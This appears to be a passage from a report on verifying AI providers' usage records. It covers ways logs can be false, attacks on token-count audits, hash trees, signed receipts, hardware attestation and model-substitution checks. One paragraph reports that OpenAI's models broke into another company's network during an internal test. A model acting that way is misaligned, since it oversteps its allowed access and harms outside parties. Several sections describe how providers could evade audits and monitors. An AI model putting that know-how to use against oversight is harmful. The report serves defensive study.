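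A preservation order from the regulator would help by stopping the provider from deleting a named account's text while the regulator sought permission to read it. OpenAI and Anthropic already make exceptions to their deletion rules for legal requirements. The order would not recover text the provider had already deleted or never stored.

For most customers, monthly totals combined with inspection and preservation orders seem a better tradeoff than a continuous copy of the usage records. The case for a continuous copy is stronger for restricted models such as Mythos, because the recipient would have far fewer records to study and the customers would already have accepted close scrutiny as a condition of access.

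### Reporting under a code

A provider could further reduce the loss of privacy by replacing each account name in the records it sends with a code, such as R7K2, and using the same code every time. A regulator could then see that R7K2 sent 40,000 requests to a restricted model in one night. To find out who R7K2 is, the regulator would need an order from a court or another authority named in law.

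The obvious way to make such a code is to put the account number through a hash function, which turns any input into a string that nobody can feasibly reverse. But if there are only 10 million accounts, a laptop can hash every account number within seconds and look for the match. The provider therefore has to mix in a secret key *K*:

code = H(*K*, account number)

Without *K*, the regulator can't rebuild the list. If the provider keeps *K*, a court can order it to hand over the name behind one code. This is simple, but the provider learns whom the regulator is investigating.

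Alternatively, the provider could encrypt the customer's name, attach it to the record and leave the decryption key with an office of the court. The regulator would send the office the order and the record, and the office would decrypt that one name without involving the provider. The court could also split the key between two offices, so that a leak or abuse at one would not be enough to identify customers.

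Codes make it harder to detect misuse across companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic use different keys, the same customer has two unrelated codes, and the regulator can't add up its activity across both companies. The companies could both derive the code from a company registration number with a shared key, but a leak of that key would expose customers of both. Changing the codes every month would prevent the regulator from building a long history of each customer, but it would also have split the 45-day campaign across three sets of codes, for April, May and June.

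Some customers would be recognisable anyway. If one account produces a fifth of a provider's traffic, a well-informed analyst can probably guess whose it is. The provider could round the token counts and give only the hour of each request, but that would make it harder for investigators to match a record to an attack when they know its time to the minute.

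## Why records made by the checked party are weak evidence

Suppose the provider does everything the regulator asked: it keeps its usage records for years, delivers them on time and keeps each customer's code unchanged. The regulator still has only the provider's own account of what it sold and to whom, and the fifth premise is that this account is true.

### Accuracy, integrity and completeness

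A log is accurate if its entries match what happened. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since the gateway wrote it, and it is complete if everything that happened has an entry. A log can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose a restricted model answers ten requests in one day. Eight come from the hospital tester, which the provider has approved. The other two come from the software firm, which the provider has not approved, but the gateway lets them through by mistake. A regulator then asks whether any unapproved customer used the model. It might receive any of these logs.

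| Log | What it contains | Accurate | Unaltered | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight entries, all for the hospital tester. An engineer later corrected a wrong token count and left no note. | Yes | No | No |
| B | Nine entries. The gateway missed one of the firm's requests and put the other under the hospital tester. Nobody has touched the log since. | No | Yes | No |
| C | Ten entries. An employee later moved the firm's two requests to the hospital tester's account. | No | No | Yes |

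All three logs list only the hospital tester, so the regulator would wrongly conclude that the provider had kept unapproved customers out. The regulator doesn't know there were ten requests, so it has no reason to suspect that eight entries are too few.

A tamper-evident log, which lets an outsider detect later changes, would expose the edits to A and C. In A, though, the regulator would find a harmless correction and not learn of the two missing requests. The log would not expose B, because the entry was already false when the gateway first wrote it.

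### Honest errors and deliberate ones

Most faults in a log can arise either by accident or on purpose.

| Fault | An honest cause | A deliberate version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or model | A software update changes how the gateway counts tokens | The provider pads the count or names a less restricted model |
| Wrong account | The billing system matches a charge to the wrong job | The provider moves a request to an approved customer |
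| Missing entry | The logging server fails while the model keeps answering | The provider removes entries from the regulator's copy |
| Use outside the gateway | Staff test the model through an internal tool with its own logs | The provider gives a favoured customer a private route |

Errors become more likely when several companies handle one job. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that reach models through a broker. The agent makes many of its calls after the customer has authorised the job, and the evidence for the bill is spread over several companies' systems. A bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another, and the total will still look right if the two amounts are similar. A genuine usage record can also be attached to the wrong job.

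Some fields in a provider's usage records are accurate but easy to misread. Ansari points out that the location data that providers offer today covers where a platform admits and routes a request, but doesn't establish which hardware ran the model. A regulator enforcing a rule about where a model may run could therefore read an accurate entry and reach the wrong conclusion.

Random losses from a provider's logs are a problem for oversight mainly because they give the provider an excuse for missing records. If a logging system loses one entry in 10,000, a provider that handles a billion requests a day would lose 100,000 entries daily. A distillation campaign of 5,000 requests would probably lose one entry or none, so investigators could still see it. But if the regulator learns from another source that the software firm's two requests are missing, the provider can blame the known fault, and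 the regulator will struggle to prove otherwise.

Customers correct only some of these errors. The software firm has reason to complain if its bill is too high, but little reason if it is too low. It has no reason to report a missing entry that would have shown it using a model without approval.

### What the provider gains by misreporting

A provider that charges by the token wants a record of every paid request, but it also earns more if it overcounts the tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work that the payer can't observe. The provider sees each token as the model generates it, while the customer sees only the finished text and pays for however many tokens the provider reports.

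Competition can make overcounting more attractive. If a dishonest provider charges 20% less per token than an honest rival and reports 25% more tokens, it earns as much per answer as the rival does. It also attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

Liability gives the provider a motive to leave a sale to an unapproved customer out of its records, or to record it under a different account name.

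The billing motive can outweigh this one when the same record produces both the invoice and the regulator's report. To hide the sale, the provider must then give up the payment or charge for it under another description. Suppose a provider cares only about money, and let

- *R* be the revenue it gives up by hiding the sale,
- *p* the chance that a true record leads to a penalty *L*,
- *q* the chance that someone discovers a false record, and
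- *F* the penalty for falsifying it.

Hiding the sale pays if

*pL* > *R* + *qF*

If a customer spends $50,000, the penalty for the sale is also $50,000, and a true record leads to that penalty half the time, the expected penalty is $25,000. The provider does better by keeping the payment and the true record than by giving up both, even if nobody could discover a falsification.

If the penalty is $2 million instead, the expected penalty rises to $1 million, and the revenue hardly matters. With a $5 million penalty for falsification, the provider is better off being honest only if the chance of discovery is above 19%. That threshold rises to 20% if the provider can collect the $50,000 and still hide the sale from the regulator. The billing motive therefore deters a provider from falsifying records of minor breaches much more than records of serious ones.

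A provider may also be able to hide information from a regulator without losing revenue. It can keep one set of records for invoices and send the regulator another. The price doesn't depend on whether the provider verified the customer or how dangerous a classifier judged the request to be, so falsifying those fields doesn't reduce revenue. The provider also loses no revenue by hiding usage when the customer is using free credits or has already paid a flat monthly fee.

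A provider could act on both motives in the same log. Suppose ten requests use 1,000 tokens each. If the provider deletes two entries and records 1,250 tokens for each of the other eight, the total is still 10,000. An auditor who compared the total with the provider's computing capacity would find no discrepancy.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and their employees may refuse to falsify records or may report it. Velasco and colleagues consider the objection that misreporting would break a provider's own terms of service and risk its reputation. They reply that firms with reputations to protect have done such things before, citing falsified emissions data in the car industry and market manipulation in finance. They also note that a growing number of small providers have less reputation to lose. The car and finance examples show that reputation sometimes fails as a safeguard,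 but not how often it would fail among AI companies.

Another approach is to remove the provider's motive to misreport. Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, since the customer can count characters. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that depend on the characters alone leave the provider nothing to gain from misreporting how it split the text. A provider could set the new price by multiplying its price per token by its average number of tokens per character. It would lose money on some answers, especially in languages other than English, where each token tends to cover fewer characters. For one small model and a 20% profit margin, 92.4% of answers stayed profitable.

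Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its answers longer, and it doesn't remove the motive to hide mistakes to avoid liability. A regulator could weaken that motive by reducing the penalty for providers that report their own mistakes. In the example above, halving the $2 million penalty for a provider that reports honestly would lower the chance of discovery needed to deter concealment from 19% to 9%.

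### Can an outsider check a token count?

Researchers have studied token counts more closely than any other part of usage records. Token counts should be among the easier fields to check, because customers can see at least some of what they pay for and have money at stake. Most of the studies simulate dishonest providers using models that anyone can download. They show what a provider could do, but none shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reports false counts.

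A provider can overcount tokens without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from Velasco and colleagues, a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and doubles the charge.

One remedy is to publish the probability the model gave each possible token. Many services discard unlikely tokens and choose from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a set share *p*, such as 95%. A customer who knew the probabilities could reject any split of the text containing a token the service would have discarded. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

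But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that divides a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true split if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it overcharged by up to 11.2% when *p* was 99%, 1.8% when *p* was 95%, and 0.28% when *p* was 90%. The model was set to give unusually varied answers, which helps the provider because more splits are plausible. The provider could also publish false probabilities, which would defeat the remedy.

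#### An auditor with access to the model

An auditor who can run the model has a better chance of detecting misreported token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for this case. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives an answer with its reported token count. The auditor then uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The difference between the reported count and the estimate is the evidence, *E*.

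The auditor starts with a score *M* of 1 and updates it after each answer:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

The number λ controls how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, the differences average to zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which limits the chance of ever flagging an honest provider to at most 5%.

With λ at 0.07, the value used for the Llama model, a provider that reported one extra token in every answer would push the test statistic past 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, it would take 16 answers. Real answers vary, so the researchers ran simulations with three small models. The test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, with up to 100 answers per audit, and the test never flagged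 the provider.

The auditor can use answers that customers saved before the audit began, so a provider can't pass the audit just by behaving well while it is under way. But the auditor also needs the probabilities of the model that the provider actually runs, and must get them from the provider. Velasco and colleagues think the law could require providers to hand these over. They point to Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk AI system when other checks have proved insufficient.

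#### Reasoning that the customer can't see

Providers often hide a model's reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on it, but still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

The software firm has the same problem with its contract summary. Of the 3,100 output tokens in the sample record, 2,400 were reasoning tokens, so the firm can count only about 700 itself. The summary would have looked the same if the provider had recorded 4,800 reasoning tokens.

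*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the answer. It cites a single benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. An overcount of 10% would have added more than $6,000 to the bill.

One method lets an auditor check a provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens without reading all the reasoning. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks and converts the blocks and their tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then gives the auditor a short code that commits the provider to the whole set of embeddings. The auditor asks for a sample, confirms that it matches the code, and uses small neural networks to judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the sample fails, the auditor tries more blocks. If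 they all fail, the provider may have to reveal the original text.

The method caught up to 94.7% of cases when a provider added three fake tokens for every real one, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. A modest overcount would therefore often go undetected, although it would also earn the provider less. The method also makes mistakes about honest providers, because the check that compares a block with the answer accepted only 87.9% of genuine blocks, perhaps because real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer.

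#### Audits that rely on the provider's evidence

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked three audit methods from the position of a dishonest provider. Each method required the auditor to rely on something the provider supplied.

| Audit method | What the auditor relied on | Inflation that went undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Embeddings of reasoning text that the provider chose | 1,469% |
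| *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* | An estimate of reasoning length, learned from the provider's data | 247% |
| Velasco and colleagues | The tokens that the provider reported | 50.85% |

An increase of 1,469% turns a $100 bill into about $1,569. This was possible because the auditor checked whether the text was relevant to the answer, which doesn't show that the model wrote it while answering. The provider could also run the audit privately and submit only material that would pass. When the researchers adapted their attack to an obvious countermeasure, they still achieved an increase of 687%.

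The largest figure probably overstates the danger for long reasoning. Hoque and colleagues used only examples from one public dataset that had two to seven blocks of 256 tokens. They found that shorter reasoning generally allowed more inflation, and frontier models can reason at much greater length.

The 50.85% result can be reconciled with the guarantee that the statistical test always catches a dishonest provider. Velasco and colleagues calculated how long detection takes for a provider that misreports in the same way throughout, and they acknowledge that a provider whose behaviour changes would need a more refined analysis. The provider in Hoque and colleagues' study mixed overcounts with undercounts, so its reports looked consistent in aggregate even though individual counts were false.

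Hoque and colleagues conclude that the evidence must come from something the provider doesn't control. They suggest secure hardware that can attest to the software it runs, cryptographic proofs of the computation, or a third party that reruns the request.

#### Accurate counts of padded answers

Even an accurate token count can hide misconduct. A provider could secretly instruct its model to write at length, then charge the customer for the extra tokens, which the model really did produce. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built five versions of this scheme in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy on test questions fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points.

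They also found a way to detect padded answers. The auditor sends the same question twice, adding a request for a longer answer the second time. An ordinary service writes much more the second time. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them.

In laboratory tests, the method had an average detection rate of 85.1% and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. The researchers then tried it on 15 real services and flagged seven. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce, on average, less than one false alarm among 15 services, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all seven flags.

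The result does not prove fraud, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the answers, even if the provider believes that longer answers are better. They also assume that the services report their token counts accurately, so the seven cases are not evidence of false records. They cite audits of commercial gateways that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%, which may be more direct evidence.

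A regulator checking access to a restricted model has less evidence than these auditors. Suppose a provider verified the software firm in June but recorded the date as March. The false date affects neither the model's answers nor the firm's invoice. The firm may never see the entry, and if it does, it may prefer the false date.

### Use that has no customer

A provider also uses its own models. Its staff test them, and it may run agents to write code or measure what a new model can do. This use needn't pass through the gateway that serves customers.

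In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an internal test. The test involved no outside customer, so there was no customer identity for OpenAI to check, and even a complete and accurate log of customer requests could have left out the whole episode.

Billing doesn't help the provider here, because no customer pays for an internal test or checks an invoice for it. The liability motive remains. OpenAI presumably kept technical records of the test, since engineers need them to measure a model's performance, but an outsider would again depend on OpenAI to hand over all of them.

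The company whose network the models entered was in a better position than a regulator reading the gateway's log, because it could examine its own computers. An intrusion leaves traces on somebody else's machines, but if a model designed a toxin during an internal test and no one acted on the design, there might be no victim and no outside record.

A regulator that asks for complete records has to specify what they should cover. If it asks for every customer request, the records will leave out internal tests, training runs in which the model can use tools, and copies of the model on other machines. Asking for a record of every time the model runs would include all of these, but the provider would have to connect logs that it built for different purposes, and the records would contain far more data, much of it from routine engineering.

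### How ratings change when the provider may be dishonest

Ansari calls the company that runs a model and serves its answers the "deployer". His favourable readiness ratings assume that the deployer cooperates. He also rated all twenty mechanisms against deployers that try to defeat them, for example by lying about which model they are running.

He rated the 20 mechanisms against deployers with low, medium and high capability, which gave 60 ratings. Only 11 were "adequate", while 20 were "partial" and 29 "inadequate". Nine of the adequate ratings were for deployers with low capability, two were for those with medium capability, and none were for those with high capability. The mechanisms did better against users, for whom many were designed. Thirteen were adequate against a user with low capability.

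Usage records score poorly on this test. Ansari did not rate the metering of requests and tokens as adequate against a deployer at any level of capability, and rated account identity and request tracing as adequate only against a deployer with low capability. At the medium level, Ansari rated only two mechanisms as adequate, and both rely on cryptography: hardware that attests to what it is running, and digital signatures on an agent's use of tools.

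He finds no mechanism adequate against a deployer with high capability, rating seventeen inadequate and three partial. But he has in mind a state that runs the model on its own machines, beyond the reach of any commercial platform's filters and logs. OpenAI falsifying its own gateway's records would be a different case, because the company would have great technical skill and full control of the system but would also have to worry about customers, employees and courts.

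The ratings are judgments based on published research and company documentation, and Ansari did not attack any of the systems. The second rater checked seven mechanisms for readiness and agreed with him on five. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.74 when small disagreements counted less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The second rater did not check the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against dishonest deployers.

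Ansari also rated some mechanisms as though companies already offered them, which makes the results look better than current practice. He rated reports on what a model can do as adequate for detecting that somebody had modified a model, but flagged these ratings as possibly too generous. He acknowledges that a capable adversary could skip the evaluation, test a different model or disclose only the favourable results.

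## Proving that a record was not altered

In one of the false logs described earlier, an employee moved two requests from the software firm's account to the hospital tester's after the gateway had logged them. The regulator could have caught the edit if it had kept a small piece of data that depended on every entry in its original form. A hash function can produce one, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output.

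### Hash chains

To build a hash chain, the gateway hashes each new entry together with the hash before it:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

After ten entries, *c*₁₀ depends on all ten. If the employee then edits entry 4, *c*₄ and every later value change. A regulator that received *c*₁₀ on the day it was computed can recompute the chain from the entries the provider hands over a year later and will get a different result.

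A hash chain can prove that a record was not altered only if someone outside the provider holds the chain's last value. Otherwise the provider can edit an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, which would take a laptop less than an hour for a billion entries. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that approves or blocks AI agents' actions and keeps a hash chain of its decisions. Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full access to the database could rewrite the whole chain undetected unless the end of the chain was also stored elsewhere. A provider that sends out the last value every hour can still rewrite whatever it has recorded since it last sent one.

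A provider can use a hash chain and still delete prompts. Kodathala's gateway encrypts messages before storing them. To delete someone's data, it erases the encrypted content but leaves the row in place, so the chain stays unbroken. A provider that deletes text after 30 days can therefore keep a log without gaps.

Checking a single entry in a chain can require disclosing many others. Suppose the regulator holds the last value of a million-entry chain, and the software firm wants to show that its request was recorded near the beginning. The provider would have to hand over nearly a million later entries, most of them about other customers.

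### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes the same check much shorter. Suppose the gateway has eight usage records. It hashes each record to get A to H, then hashes neighbouring pairs of results, repeating until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                 root
              /        \
         ABCD            EFGH
        /    \          /    \
      AB      CD      EF      GH
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
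    A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

The regulator keeps only the root. If the software firm's contract summary is record 3, the provider can prove that the tree contains it by sending the record and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The regulator then does the following:

1. Hash the record to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH, and compare the result with the root.

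If the provider had changed the record after sending the root, the last step would give a value that doesn't match the root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a billion records, it needs 30 hashes.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a tree of this kind for website certificates. Before hashing, the log adds a byte with one value to every record and a byte with another value to every pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

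The proof doesn't include other customers' records, but it does include D, the hash of a neighbouring record. Someone could uncover that record by guessing its contents and hashing each guess, as with hashed account numbers. A gateway can prevent this by adding a random number to every record before hashing it.

#### Proving that an old log is the beginning of a new one

A log grows, so its root keeps changing. A consistency proof lets the regulator confirm that the provider only added records. Suppose the log had six records on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of ABCD with EF. On Tuesday the provider sends ABCD, EF and GH. The regulator hashes ABCD with EF and checks the result against Monday's root. It then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, hashes ABCD with EFGH, and checks that result against Tuesday's root.

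The regulator computed both roots from the same two hashes, ABCD and EF, so the first six records can't have changed in between. For a log of a million records, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. If an engineer corrected an old token count in place, the next proof would fail, so the provider should add corrections as new entries instead.

#### Why outsiders must compare roots

A provider can keep two logs, for example showing the regulator one with eight entries and customers another with all ten. Each log passes its own consistency proofs because the provider only adds entries to it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem.

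Recipients can guard against this by comparing the roots they receive. If the provider signs each root along with the number of records it covers, two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that it kept two logs. Customers, auditors and regulators can exchange roots, which are only 32 bytes long, without revealing any usage. Once the two logs differ, the provider can never merge them without failing a consistency proof, so to avoid detection it must prevent recipients of one log's roots from comparing them with recipients of the other's for as long as the logs exist.

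### Certificate Transparency

Hash trees already protect the certificate system that billions of people rely on when they browse the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the attack as a wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency.

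Certificate Transparency makes website certificates public so that somebody can notice a bad one, but it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing it. An authority submits each certificate to logs run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the log's hash tree. Many browsers reject a certificate without evidence that at least two logs have accepted it. Website owners, or monitoring services acting for them, search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

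Unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed even when they appear in public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests. It had submitted them to the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

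Cloudflare runs a certificate monitoring service for its customers but still missed these certificates. The service didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't built good enough filters for the many certificates issued for its names, and because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains. Its staff then misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It has since stopped emailing monitoring customers about certificates it issued for them itself, so that they are more likely to read the remaining alerts.

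Cloudflare also called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that would have relied on these certificates don't, so Fina could have left them out of the logs and the certificates would still have worked in those programs.

A model gateway lacks several features that make Certificate Transparency work. A website owner wants to find a false certificate in its name, but an unapproved customer doesn't want to expose its use of a restricted model. Certificate logs are public, but a provider can't publish its customers' usage. A customer's software also accepts a model's answer whether or not the provider has logged the request.

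### Signed receipts

The customer's software could behave more like a browser and insist on a receipt. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a receipt that providers could add to existing APIs. The customer asks for the receipt in its request and includes a random number, which helps it detect a reused receipt. The provider hashes the request and the answer, signs the two hashes together, and attaches the signature to the answer. If the customer marks the receipt as required, a provider that can't supply one should return an error.

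Many services send an answer in pieces. Guan's design links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request, so the customer can detect a missing, added or reordered piece. The provider can also sign intermediate points in the chain. If the connection breaks before the last piece arrives, the customer still has proof of what it received up to the last signature.

To protect the usage log, the receipt would also need to contain the usage record and a promise to add it to the hash tree, say within a day. If the provider later deletes the entry, the software firm, or an investigator who obtains the firm's receipt, can demand an inclusion proof against the root that the regulator holds. The provider can't produce one, and it can't deny the promise, because nobody else has the key that signed the receipt. Laurie and colleagues treat such a broken promise as evidence of misbehavior by a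 certificate log's operator.

The receipt doesn't show whether someone deleted the entry on purpose or a server failed. But a law or contract could make the missing entry itself a breach, and then the provider would gain little by blaming its software.

Kodathala's gateway also issues receipts, as square barcodes that people can check from a screenshot. Across eight ways of sending them, an average of 94% remained readable and valid, and the checker accepted none of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key. But the receipts use HMAC, a method in which the same secret key both creates and checks the code. Anyone who can check a receipt could therefore have forged it, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute between a customer and a provider. Guan instead uses a digital signature, which the provider makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one.

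Receipts would also help people who buy from resellers. A shadow service that sells "GPT-5" but runs a small open-source model couldn't produce OpenAI's signature. The buyer would have to check the signature against OpenAI's key, since a valid signature from the reseller would prove only that the reseller had signed.

The design exists as a prototype that Guan tested locally. Guan states that a receipt doesn't identify the model's weights, rule out a hidden prompt or make the signer honest. If a provider records the wrong model name, it will sign a receipt with that name, so the customer needs other evidence of which model ran.

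### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and produce a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the program's code. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code. A checker sends a random number, and the hardware signs that number and the hash with a key that the checker can trace to the manufacturer. The checker compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.

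A regulator could approve gateway software that writes a record before it passes any request to the model, and then require an attestation from the provider's chip that this software is running. If the key for signing receipts also stayed inside the protected program, the provider's staff couldn't use it to sign false ones. The regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the code. The approved code could also have a bug that assigns a request to the wrong customer, and the attestation would still be valid.

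Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a related check in a simulation of organisations whose AI agents work together. Before an agent runs, their software compares the agent's model, tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions. Without protection, the simulated system never stopped an attacker who swapped in another model, and it stopped altered instructions in 27% of trials. With the checks, it stopped both in every trial. All of their security checks together added about 174 microseconds to each request.

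These perfect scores come from a simulation in which the software reported the configuration accurately. The simulation compared values inside a single program and used no signed hardware reports. It shows that the comparison catches a swapped model when the checker receives a true report, but a dishonest provider would falsify the report.

### Checking which model produced an answer

An auditor without access to the hardware can check a service's answers for signs of which model produced them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, an openly available family of models, gave answers that were statistically incompatible with those of the official version. Some of these services may have used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

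Large substitutions are fairly easy to catch. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tested providers that claimed to run a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family but ran a much smaller Qwen model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest cases, its method caught an average of 92.5% of substitutions across six pairs of models, with a range of 69% to 100%. At that threshold, an honest provider tested weekly would expect a false accusation about once every two years.

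Subtle changes are harder to detect from text alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier recognised quantised versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* also cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions.

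#### Rerunning the model

A checker that has the model can do much better by rerunning it. But it can't simply compare the new answer with the recorded one, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change a word and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

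*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting values with those in the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all the tokens at once.

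The fingerprints for the contract summary's 3,100 output tokens would take up about 25 kilobytes, 50 times as much as a 500-byte usage record. A provider could store that much per request for a restricted model, but a billion requests of that length each day would produce 25 terabytes of fingerprints.

In their own tests of TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that its fixed threshold misses small deviations such as quantisation. The disagreement seems to be mainly about the threshold, since Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantisation from TOPLOC's fingerprints when they trained a classifier to read them.

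*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a training project that relied on outsiders' computers. Checking answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The checkers could also check just a random sample, and because the computers' owners didn't know which answers would be in it, they had a reason to be honest about all of them. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 500 answers and a checker samples 1% of all answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will be checked.

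Fingerprints prove that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider can write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and produce perfect fingerprints. This resembles the attack on token audits by Hoque and colleagues.

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, a method that can help show whether a provider altered a record of a model's output. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value, or seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should choose the same token, and in tests they did so more than 98% of the time. Where the tokens differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token is from its own choice. A provider that inserted its own text would produce many large differences.

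| Method | Change in the model | Output tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit quantisation | About 300 |
| Token-DiFR | Lower precision in the model's working memory | Usually 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation-DiFR, which compares internal numbers | 4-bit quantisation | As few as 2 |

These results come from three fairly small open models. Token-DiFR worked less well when the provider and checker used different hardware, and in that setting it missed the smallest changes for one model.

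Such checks can also find honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's usage records would have contained the correct model name throughout, although customers were getting worse service than they would expect from that model.

Outsiders can't rerun a prompt on a closed model such as Claude because they don't have the weights. A regulator would need a copy of the weights or supervised access to the provider's machines. It would also need the original prompt and answer, so it would have to check before the provider deleted them. It ordinarily couldn't check usage by customers with zero retention.

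### Zero-knowledge proofs

To use zero-knowledge proofs, the provider would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would send a mathematical proof that the model with those weights produced that output from that input. The checker could verify the proof without seeing the weights, rerunning the model or trusting a chip.

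Generating and checking proofs is far too slow at present. Ong and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that took 986 seconds to generate a proof for one computation of a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to validate it. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. Karvonen and colleagues instead attribute the 986 seconds to the commitment and the 803 seconds to the proof, which would mean the provider does both steps. They also cite a newer system that took 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

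These estimates assume that the provider repeats the work for every token, which may be pessimistic. But even if the process were a thousand times faster, a customer would wait more than half an hour for an answer, instead of 23 days.

### What the major APIs offer

Ansari also looked for these techniques in his survey of four providers, using documentation saved in May 2026. None of the four offered an outside auditor a complete version of any technique.

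| Technique | Closest offering | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Anthropic and Google sign a model's reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it later | A signature that covers the whole exchange and that outsiders can check |
| Secure hardware | Google and Amazon offer it to cloud customers for their own programs | An attestation for answers from the model API |
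| Zero-knowledge proof | None | A method fast enough for a frontier model |

Ansari estimates that providers could attest to their model services within two or three years, and attributes the delay to commercial decisions rather than missing technology. Signed receipts should be even easier to offer, since Guan's design uses standard hashes and signatures. Providers have had little reason to offer either, because neither changes the output that customers receive.

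### Entries missing from the start

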